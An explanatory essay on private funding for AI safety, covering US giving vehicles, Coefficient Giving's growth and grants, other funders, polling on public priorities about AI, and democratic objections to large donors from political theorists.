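# AI Safety Philanthropy and the Democratic Critique of Large Donors

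## Who funds AI safety and how foundations work

AI safety philanthropy is private giving for work that aims to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence, meaning the risk of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. It funds technical research, policy institutes, training programmes and advocacy. Most of the money comes from a few people who grew rich in technology. The largest grantmaker in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

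Political theorists have long asked whether a democracy should welcome gifts on this scale. Rob Reich, a Stanford theorist who wrote *Just Giving*, debated the question in July 2026 with Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving. Asterisk, a magazine that receives funding from Coefficient Giving, published the debate as *What should we do about all this AI money?* In it, Reich defined big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence", which makes it a form of power. For AI safety, the question is whether a couple with a Facebook fortune should be allowed to spend a billion dollars a year on a danger that most voters do not put first. Any answer has to start with how US law lets rich people give, who decides where the money goes, and how large the sums are.

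### The legal forms of giving

A wealthy American can give through several kinds of legal entity, which differ in how much they must pay out and how much they must disclose to the public.

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person or family. For that reason, the IRS, the US tax authority, holds foundations to stricter rules than other charities. They owe a tax on their investment income, and most must distribute a minimum each year, which Fortune (2026) puts at 5% of assets. According to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, a foundation that falls short owes a penalty tax of 30%, rising to 100% if it doesn't correct the shortfall. A foundation that distributes more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for five years. Most foundations give more than the minimum, and the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) reports an aggregate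 payout rate of about 8%. Each foundation also files a public return that names its major donors and lists its grants.

Private foundations and public charities are the two types of charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Public charities raise money more widely than foundations and usually run their own programmes. According to PKF O'Connor Davies, this is why Congress set no minimum payout for them. Like foundations, they file annual returns, but they need not tell the public who their donors are. Donors can deduct gifts to either type from their taxable income, and the law limits how much either may lobby. Donors to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, get no deduction, but the organisation may lobby freely. It also has no minimum payout and can keep donors' names out of its public return.

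A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes how one works for someone with shares in a company about to go public. The donor opens an account, moves the shares in, takes the tax deduction, and puts off choosing a recipient for a year, a decade or indefinitely. These accounts hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, well above the rate for foundations. But sponsors do not report figures for each account, and the Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell an account that has been dormant for years from one that gives steadily. Sponsors also do not have to reveal their major donors. The researcher Helen Flannery, in an article excerpted by TaxProf Blog, suggested that some foundations may be using these accounts to support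 politically active charities without leaving a public trace.

Some donors hold or manage their philanthropic money through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business entity. An LLC has no minimum payout and can invest in companies as easily as it can make gifts, but the donor gets no tax deduction until the LLC gives money to a charity. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits, lists anonymity and flexibility among the attractions of LLCs. Because LLCs do not have to report their activities, there is little public data on how many donors use them or why.

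Coefficient Giving uses nearly all of these at once. Its *Our Structure* lists the entities that award the grants it recommends: a public charity, donor-advised funds, a 501(c)(4) named the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and the Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to Tuna and Moskovitz. The staff who investigate those grants work at an LLC that makes no grants itself. Tuna chairs the LLC's board, whose members include Moskovitz, Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Grants paid by the foundation are listed under Good Ventures' name, but when a donor-advised fund pays, the sponsor's tax return does not show which account the money came from.

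### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011. By Tuna's account, they had plenty of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. Most people told them to follow their passions. "That advice didn't get us very far," Tuna said in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They joined with GiveWell, which Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky had founded in 2007, to look for giving opportunities beyond GiveWell's usual range, rather than hiring a foundation staff. This joint project began as GiveWell Labs, later became the Open Philanthropy Project, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures still has no staff of its own.

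The organisation made its first AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for years she did not fully share her colleagues' sense of urgency, and that she changed her mind because evidence of AI progress accumulated and she trusted the people closest to it. Berger, who came to work on global health, was also sceptical at first. So the decision to prioritise AI came largely from specialist staff, whom the donors chose to back.

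The new name marked a plan to serve other donors as well. By then, the organisation had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and was turning its programmes into funds that anyone with enough money could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in total giving for 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, so the couple supplied roughly four-fifths of the money.

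Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the rest. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. As late as March, Berger had warned in the CEO letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Coefficient Giving says it is accelerating because many experts now think that AI powerful enough to transform society could arrive within a few years, and because a great deal of new money may soon enter the field, which organisations will be able to use well only if they have already grown.

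Individual grants have grown along with the total. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the training programme now called MATS, in 2019, was $250,000, when the programme was a side project of some people around Stanford. Its largest AI safety grant, in 2026, was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous methods of alignment, meaning ways to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be deceptive, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and publishes data on it, has a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four.

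Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving would give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. About half of that is a one-off $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That would leave roughly $1 billion for everything else, including farm animals, biosecurity and housing, which is hard to reconcile with the total of more than $1 billion for AI safety alone. The most likely explanation is that Coefficient Giving counts a commitment in full when it approves it, even if the cash goes out over several years.

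### The other funders

The fullest public tally of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small platform where funders make grants publicly. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
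| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $7 million | no figure |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because it includes a wider fund for global catastrophic risks. But the database behind Manifund's figure is incomplete. On 1 November 2026, it lacked the grants to Resolution and Redwood.

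The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 as a vehicle for the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time recommenders assess applications, and the fund recommended 115 grants totaling $63 million in its main 2026 round. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors and designs their giving plans, and donors give most of the money it moves on its recommendation. It set a target of $200 million for 2026 on a web page that it has since taken down. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI in its own name and made only eight grants in 2025.

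The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because its wealth is a stake of about 26% in the AI company OpenAI. In June 2026 it said it was finalising over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. The foundation is a public charity, so it has no minimum payout, but Berger told the Asterisk audience he suspected it would eventually become a private foundation. If it did, the 5% rule would require it to pay out about $11 billion a year, based on the roughly $220 billion its stake was worth in May 2026.

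### The projected wave of AI wealth

That stake is the largest part of a much-discussed forecast in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She added up three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI came to about $220 billion, with the company valued at $850 billion. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $90 billion if they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion. For Anthropic's employees, she started from an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion in donor-advised funds when the company was valued at $350 billion. Scaled to the newer valuation, that would be about $51 billion to $103 billion, and she used $60 billion. The three pools total $370 billion, and paying out 10% a year would give $37 billion annually.

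Both numbers in that last multiplication are uncertain. The $370 billion depends on what two young companies are worth and on whether people keep their pledges. Anthropic has since gone public, but *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) collected comments on the chance that the leading AI companies' value or revenue will fall by 80% within two years, and one commenter put it above 10%. The 10% payout rate is a guess between the 5% to 9% that foundations average and the 20% to 25% for donor-advised funds, and it assumes that donors find enough they want to fund. If valuations doubled and the rate rose to 15%, Ransohoff's figure would be closer to $100 billion a year. None of these sums is only for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, also lists curing diseases among its priorities.

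Reich told the Asterisk audience that the estimate could be radically too high or radically too low. It could be too high because, he said, even the wealthy tend to give a flat 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield only $4 billion to $6 billion a year. He expects wealth advisers to steer newly rich Anthropic employees into donor-advised funds, where the money can sit invested while the sponsor collects fees on it. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that some accounts stay untouched for a lifetime despite that average, and that young people with full-time jobs are likely to leave theirs alone.

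Reich is comparing somewhat different things, though. His 1% to 1.5% is the rate at which rich people give, while Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already inside a charitable vehicle or promised to one. The OpenAI Foundation's shares, about three-fifths of the total, already belong to a nonprofit, so Reich's doubts apply most strongly to the other $150 billion or so.

The case for a higher rate of spending rests on what these donors believe. If they expect AI to bring material abundance in ten or twenty years, charity may have fewer needs to meet after that, which gives them strong reason to spend before then. Those who also fear a catastrophe along the way have a second reason to spend soon. Reich argued that donors with "the courage of their convictions" would spend quickly, at rates well above those at which earlier fortunes have been spent.

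### Small sums and few hands

AI safety receives a very small share of American charitable giving. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) counts gifts of every kind, and Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI safety that year was about 0.06% of the total. Even $1 billion would be less than 0.2%. The Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Giving USA 2026 Report Deserves a Closer Look* attributes $394 billion of the total to individuals and $117 billion to foundations. Ransohoff's $37 billion would add about 6% to the total. That is large for a single donor, at four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual giving, but Berger noted that it is roughly what the US government cut from foreign aid in 2025. Reich reminded the same audience that federal, state and local budgets are far larger still.

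Within AI safety, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone is several times larger than the Alignment Project run by the British government's AI Security Institute, which has a little over £27 million, partly from companies and private donors. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government research agencies, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on the interpretability and control of AI. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 giving that Manifund attributes to named funders. Its share of the 2026 estimates is a little over half, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to grow. Some of the smaller funders are not fully independent of Coefficient Giving. It helped pay Longview's early running costs, and in 2026 Moskovitz became the second donor to Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, giving $29 million to its main round, while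 Tallinn gave $34 million.

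## How far funders' priorities differ from the public's

Critics of AI safety philanthropy often claim that rich donors are spending on a danger most people hardly think about. Polls from the second half of 2026 only partly support this. Almost no Americans name AI when pollsters ask for the country's most important problem. But when asked about AI directly, most people say they are worried, and large majorities want rules for it.

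### Priority, worry and support for rules

Gallup has long asked Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone from 1 to 19 July 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that fitted "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. By September the figure was 1%, according to the monthly record in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Some worry about AI may be hidden in other categories, since a person who fears losing a job to a machine might answer "unemployment", but only 1% gave that answer.

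Between March and October 2025, Gallup also asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 107 countries what their country's biggest problem was. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy led worldwide, while Americans put politics first. Those interviews came before most of the rise in American concern about AI.

People name AI much more often when they choose from a list than when they answer an open question. In early October, the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI made the top five for 21%, up from 7% in December 2025, but was still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Other issues gain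 from a list too. Only 3% named healthcare in response to Gallup's open question in September. AI now ranks roughly level with crime and taxes in both polls. Those two issues each got 1% in Gallup's poll and about the same share as AI in Navigator's.

Navigator's October survey also covered feelings about AI and regulation. A few days earlier, on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults. The table compares both polls' results with Gallup's.

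| What pollsters asked | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, with no list | Gallup | 1% named technology |
| Top five issues for president and Congress, from a list | Navigator Research | 21% chose AI |
| More anxious or more hopeful about AI | Navigator Research | 40% anxious, 27% hopeful, 26% both equally |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
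| More or less regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 66% more, 12% less |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% support, 9% oppose |

These answers are compatible. If all of Navigator's respondents answered both questions, at least 45% of them wanted more regulation of AI but left it out of their top five issues. Respondents naming a top problem have to choose it over every other problem, but they can say AI worries them without ranking it against anything. Navigator found that majorities were concerned about every AI harm it listed, from job losses to higher energy costs, which suggests that people readily agree to such questions. Quinnipiac asked only whether future systems "could potentially" be a threat to human survival, which is also easy to agree with. The 38% who were very concerned are better evidence of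 real fear than the combined 73%.

Support for rules is harder to dismiss, because Quinnipiac mentioned a downside. It also gave respondents four options for the pace of development: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% held this view and that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. That is close to what AI safety funders say they want. But many respondents may expect slower AI to burden other people rather than themselves. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept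 higher taxes or less spending on healthcare in exchange for safer AI.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they worry about AI than in whether they want it regulated. In YouGov's September survey, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But in a Navigator poll, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

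### AI in the November 2026 midterms

In April 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought that AI and data centres would be among voters' top three issues. In November, data centres were on the ballot in 41 local contests, and the side opposed to building them won 40. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them. Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning areas voted similarly.

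Whether AI appears to have decided how people voted for candidates again depends on what pollsters asked. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. In an NBC poll in October, 3% of respondents named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. A voter can call data centres a major factor and still vote mainly on something else. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

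Concern about data centres may also overlap with concern about the economy. Voters' main objection to them, according to Reason, is that they could raise electricity prices, so people who gave the cost of living as their top issue may have had data centres partly in mind. Other objections concern water and pollution. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers in September feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than in 2025. At the webinar Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that voters were not angry about any one thing AI was doing, but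 felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

At the same webinar, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One said he understood the case for regulating AI's effects on children first, but wanted broad federal oversight at once. The polls cited here don't measure worry about children's chatbots separately. The closest option, in Navigator Research's poll, combined fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to learn skills, and 35% of respondents put it among their top two concerns. The same share chose economic harm. Safety and security came first with 44%, but that option combined cyberattacks and scams with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the figure can't be used to tell how many respondents were thinking of catastrophe rather than fraud or hacking.

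Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose people while 33% chose agents. Worry about people can cover catastrophic harms as well as present ones, since a person could use AI to build a biological weapon and cause mass death, a risk that also worries AI safety funders. But the result suggests that the less common fear is loss of control to AI systems, which much of the technical research those funders support addresses.

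Voters had no simple way to act on either fear in the election, because many trust neither party on AI. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, and 33% picked a new federal agency. Navigator did not ask who should pay those experts, though in AI safety Coefficient Giving often does.

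### What a budget reveals about priorities

Coefficient Giving's priorities look very different from the public's. About a third of its giving in 2025 went to AI safety. In 2026 its two largest causes are AI safety and global health, while biosecurity and farm animals get smaller sums. These causes hardly appear in Gallup's results. In September fewer than 0.5% of Americans named diseases or viruses as the top problem, and Gallup lists no category for the treatment of animals. Foreign policy, foreign aid and a focus on other countries share a category that got 2%, and some of those answers probably came from people who think the country does too much abroad. The funder's priorities therefore differ from the public's on other causes as well as AI.

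But a funder's budget reflects more than how important it thinks each problem is. Coefficient Giving has long chosen causes by how much is at stake, how little others are spending (neglectedness) and how likely more money is to help (tractability). To see why neglectedness matters so much, suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a given problem does the same amount of good. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to *S*/*R*, where *S* combines the stakes with the chance of making progress, and *R* is current spending from all sources. If one problem has 100 times the *S* of another but 10,000 times the *R*, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good on the second problem.

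A donor could agree with voters that the cost of living matters more than anything else and still give nothing towards it, because $1 billion shared equally among Americans would come to about $3 each. The same sum could pay for much of the world's research on controlling advanced AI. Gallup also asks only about the United States today, while a funder has to decide where money will do the most good, which may be abroad or decades from now.

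Neglectedness does not explain everything, though. Coefficient Giving has sharply increased its AI safety commitments since 2024, even as other donors have been entering the field, which in the simple model makes each further dollar less valuable. Unless good projects have become much easier to find, Coefficient Giving must have raised its estimate of what is at stake or how soon. This fits its stated reason for speeding up, that powerful AI may arrive soon. Its budget therefore reflects a judgement about importance that most voters have not made.

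Looking for neglected causes also leads donors away from the public's priorities. Governments tend to spend on what voters care about, so the problems with the least money are often those that voters have not prioritized. A funder that is good at finding neglected causes will usually seem to have different priorities from the electorate.

### Where other American giving goes

Most other donors' priorities do not match the polls either. The table compares Giving USA's estimates for the main causes in 2024 with the closest answers to Gallup's open-ended question in September 2026. The last row uses Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2025.

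| Cause | Giving | Nearest answer in Gallup's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | about $147 billion | 4% (ethical, moral, religious or family decline) |
| Human services | about $91 billion | 3% (poverty, hunger, homelessness) |
| Education | about $88 billion | 1% |
| Health | about $61 billion | 3% (healthcare) |
| Arts and culture | about $25 billion | none |
| Environment and animals | about $22 billion | 1% (environment, pollution, climate change) |
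| AI safety | $0.35 billion | 1% (technology) |

Religion receives nearly a quarter of all giving, though few people call religious decline the country's main problem. The arts receive about seventy times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and have no category in Gallup's results. The government and the economy, which dominate the poll, have no obvious counterpart among charitable causes. Donors give to their own congregations and the universities they attended, and they look to the state to deal with inflation. If giving followed Gallup's percentages, AI safety would get more money, since education and the environment are mentioned about as often and receive tens of billions of dollars. The percentages are too small and too heavily rounded for a precise comparison, but they don't support the idea that AI safety is unusual in getting more than its share.

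Unusually few people decide how much philanthropic money goes to AI safety. The total mostly reflects the preferences of one couple and the staff they trust. Giving to religion, by contrast, combines the choices of millions of households, so it reflects the preferences of a large part of the public, even though it may not match poll results.

### The gap that remains

The public and the funders agree more than answers to the open question suggest. Most Americans think that advanced AI could be dangerous, and most want the government to regulate it. But they differ from the funders on how high a priority AI should be and which of its harms should come first. In November they voted against data centres, and the objections they gave were mostly about electricity, water and work. People who want "more regulation" also don't necessarily support a particular bill or research programme that a funder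 backs, so funders can't claim a mandate from the polls for their specific choices.

The difference in ranking is also shrinking quickly. In Navigator's polling, 7% of respondents put AI among their top five issues in December 2025. Ten months later that share had tripled, and it had risen in both of the last two months measured.

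## The objection that large gifts undermine political equality

If every voter ranked AI as highly as Coefficient Giving does, one couple and the staff they trust would still decide where most AI safety money goes. Political theorists who object to large gifts are mainly concerned with that unequal control, and would be even if donors always chose well. Their argument, the political-equality objection, has three premises and a conclusion:

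1. Citizens should have roughly equal say over their common affairs.
2. Large gifts decide some of those affairs.
3. Voters do not elect the donors and cannot remove them.
4. Large gifts therefore need a justification that small gifts do not.

Someone can accept all of this and still welcome a billion-dollar gift if there is a good enough reason for the donor to have so much say. The strength of the objection depends largely on what it means for a gift to "decide" something. A donor who offers a school district $50 million to adopt a particular curriculum comes close to deciding what its children learn, while one who pays for a report that legislators are free to ignore has only added to the debate.

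Large gifts differ from small ones partly because they give the donor more bargaining power. In a 2022 interview with the Prindle Institute, the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings explained that a single rich donor can negotiate with a recipient, attach conditions and check that the recipient keeps to them. Small donors rarely do any of this. But thousands of small donors giving through a nonprofit can also take control of a decision away from the people it affects, if the donors and those people are different groups.

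### The Rockefeller charter

Congress faced this objection when John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, asked it to charter a foundation through a bill dated 2 March 1910 (Rockefeller Archive Center, *Bill S. 6888*). The government was pursuing antitrust actions against his oil empire at the time, and critics called the money "tainted", according to EBSCO. HistPhil's *Philanthropy and the quest for Civic Competence* (2015) describes opponents who thought the foundation was a ruse to distract from his business practices, and others who feared it would grow powerful enough to counter the federal government. Attorney General George Wickersham called the proposal "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth", as NonProfit PRO's *Philanthropy Should Be Controversial* recounts.

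Rockefeller offered concessions, the most striking of which would have let a board appointed by Congress veto members of the foundation's own board, according to RealClearPolicy's *Is Philanthropy Anti-Democratic?* (2018). Congress still refused to grant a charter. After three years, Rockefeller's advisers turned to New York State, which granted one on 14 May 1913 with very little trouble, according to Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*. Rockefeller gave the foundation $100 million in its first year.

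The complaints about Standard Oil concerned how Rockefeller had made his fortune, whereas the fear of a private body rivalling the government applied to any donor rich enough. The proposed veto would have partly addressed that fear by giving elected representatives some say in who became a trustee. Congress did not accept the proposal, so it had no say over the trustees.

In the 1890s, Andrew Carnegie offered 46 local governments in Pennsylvania matching funds for public libraries, and 20 turned him down, NonProfit PRO reports. The public has no similar chance to refuse a grant to an AI safety laboratory, because the laboratory decides for itself whether to accept the money.

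### Reich on power and scrutiny

Reich and Berger had been arguing about philanthropy for about fifteen years when Asterisk brought them together on 9 July 2026. Clara Collier, the magazine's editor, moderated, and the audience included company founders, AI laboratory employees and people who work in philanthropy. Reich was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, separated from it.

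Reich argues that anyone who exercises power in a democracy deserves scrutiny, including generous donors. He told a story about Bill Gates watching a documentary on a social studies curriculum while exercising, liking it, and deciding to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education reform when he exercises, but lacks the money to act on them. Berger replied that giving on any scale expresses a person's own vision of a good world, and that Reich demanded too much public justification for it. Reich agreed that donors are expressing such a vision, but didn't think this entitled them to intervene in a school system.

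Six years earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had tried to show that reasoning like Reich's applies far too broadly. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* parodies *Just Giving* by replacing "charity" with "books" in Reich's sentences. In the parody, authors are also an unelected elite who claim tax deductions and try to shape public life, sometimes long after they die. Alexander suggested that if this makes philanthropy suspect, it makes writing *Just Giving* suspect too.

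Reich replied in the comments under the review. He compared coming to a public meeting with a book meant to persuade people to coming with money to pay them to carry out a project. The author has to convince people before they will do what the author wants, but the donor can get them to do it because they need the money. Reich added that donors would still have this power, and it would still call for scrutiny, if governments abolished every tax break for giving. His example of a gift to resist was a donation to a police department to pay for an officer on the donor's own block.

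This kind of power can create whole fields of research. The Rockefeller Foundation established the first American school of public health at Johns Hopkins University in 1918 and almost two dozen others in the United States and abroad in the 1920s. Wickliffe Rose, who ran a sister organisation for science education, visited leading scientists, chose the most inspiring and productive, and paid them to teach promising students, whom he also funded. He found them through a network of contacts he constantly maintained. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called this strategy "making the peaks higher", meaning that he strengthened the best institutions instead of spreading money thinly.

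AI safety funders have done something similar on a smaller scale. Coefficient Giving funds training programmes such as MATS and much of the research their graduates might go on to do. Through these grants, in which voters had no say, its staff help decide who gets the training and experience needed to become an expert. Many Americans would trust independent experts to regulate AI, so influence over who becomes an expert can turn into influence over policy.

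Reich's argument shows that the public should examine this power, but not that funders should give it up. He would accept the power if philanthropists used it to fund long-term experiments and then asked the public to adopt the results. Much technical research on AI fits that description, since companies and governments can ignore it. At the debate, he recommended Coefficient Giving to newly rich donors who want to spend quickly and effectively without hiring a large staff.

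Reich was more wary of donors who want to change government itself. He had praised a proposal to spend the new AI fortunes on government reform, and Collier pointed out that this looked like a very direct exercise of power. Reich agreed that donors become more dangerous to democracy the more they try to change public policy or build up the state's capacities. But he defended the proposal, saying its results would still need the approval of the public or a legislature.

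### Saunders-Hastings on influence and paternalism

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Saunders-Hastings distinguishes two wrongs that a gift can do, separately or together, even when it also does good. One is that rich donors gain control over matters that citizens should decide together. The other is paternalism, in which donors expect the people they help to defer to their judgement.

Her central example of donor control is again schooling. In her Prindle Institute interview, she said that the Gates Foundation had offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched its priorities. Nobody was corrupt, since the officials wanted more money for schools and the foundation wanted better schools. But states still set their priorities partly to suit a donor. She compared this to campaign finance, where people readily see a problem with a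 rich person buying influence over officials.

Good results can outweigh this loss of control, but they don't undo it. Boesch (2024), reviewing the book in *Private virtues, public vices*, quotes her denial that the benefits "always outweigh the democratic costs". Her wording leaves room for cases in which they do. She also accepts undemocratic giving as a "countervailing force" against stronger undemocratic influences, a description that AI safety funders might apply to themselves when they oppose AI companies.

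Saunders-Hastings's account of donor control fits the way AI safety funders set the field's questions. If Coefficient Giving's staff think a line of research is unpromising, the researchers have only a handful of smaller funders to turn to. The staff have this influence even if they attach no conditions to their grants, because they choose which applicants to fund. She has proposed allowing the tax deduction only for unrestricted gifts. That might reduce a donor's control over a school, but it would hardly change who selects the questions in AI safety.

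Those questions are less clearly a common affair than schooling is. Americans elect school boards, so a donor who redirects a school system takes decisions away from elected officials. When Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants in 2015, it was hardly taking over an established public programme. Public bodies that fund science also leave most choices between projects to specialists. Equal say seems more important when research turns into rules that everyone must live under than when a funder chooses between technical approaches.

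But the absence of a public programme doesn't fully excuse a donor. Speaking of aid to other countries, Saunders-Hastings warned that donors can displace democratic decisions and also keep democratic accountability from forming. A government that sees private donors funding AI safety might feel less pressure to build its own expertise. So far, the British and American governments have started research programmes despite the private funding.

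The paternalism objection applies much less well to AI safety. According to Boesch, Saunders-Hastings counts a policy as paternalistic when it both tries to restrict, manipulate, influence or circumvent someone's choices and expresses the judgement that the person is worse than the paternalist at choosing or acting on her own behalf. The policy doesn't have to be coercive. A scholarship that forbids alcohol and imposes a curfew is paternalistic even if the student could go elsewhere, because the terms imply that she can't be trusted to run her own life. Boesch doubts that this is always an insult, since a donor may sincerely believe that such rules are part of a good education and that students can't see their value in advance.

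Research on controlling AI systems doesn't impose such conditions on how anyone lives, and it would protect the donors along with everyone else. Saunders-Hastings argues that giving vaccines instead of cash need not be paternalistic where people couldn't use the cash to get vaccinated. The same reasoning covers this research, because nobody could use a cash share of Coefficient Giving's budget to buy protection from an AI catastrophe. A publicity campaign to make voters care more about AI comes closer to paternalism if the funder thinks ordinary people can't judge the risk for themselves. But AI policy is a collective decision rather than a personal one, so the more serious complaint would be that the donor had outsized influence on it.

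### Lechterman's dilemma

Lechterman's *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020) applies similar ideas to effective altruism, a movement that urges well-off people to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good they can. He described Good Ventures as the only explicitly effective altruist private foundation at the time. He argues that donors can't stay out of politics by choosing their causes carefully, because even a gift of mosquito nets has political effects.

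Donated bed nets save lives, but they don't repair the public health system that let malaria spread, and they may even weaken the pressure on a government to build a better one. They also leave a village dependent on a donor who can stop supplying nets at any time. Lechterman draws here on the republican tradition in political theory, which holds that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over something vital to them, even if that person never uses it.

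Critics who say that philanthropy treats symptoms rather than causes usually tell donors to work on political reform instead. Lechterman thinks this leads to a different wrong. He argues that treating people fairly in a debate means giving up arbitrary advantages over them, so someone with a loud voice shouldn't use it to shout down opponents at a town meeting. Greater wealth is the same kind of advantage, because having money doesn't make a person's opinion more credible. His main example is the alliance of the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations, which promoted choice, competition and performance measures in American schools for nearly two decades. Surveys found these market-oriented reforms much less popular with ordinary people than with the wealthy, but opponents had no comparable money or organisation. Donors therefore face a dilemma between easing symptoms and using their unequal influence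 to change institutions.

AI safety only partly fits the first half of this dilemma. If catastrophic risk arises because developers don't know how to align AI systems, then alignment research addresses a cause. If it arises because companies are racing one another and would skip a safe method that slowed them down, research alone leaves the cause in place, and funders have to seek changes in law or company behaviour. Most people who worry about the risk probably think both explanations are partly right.

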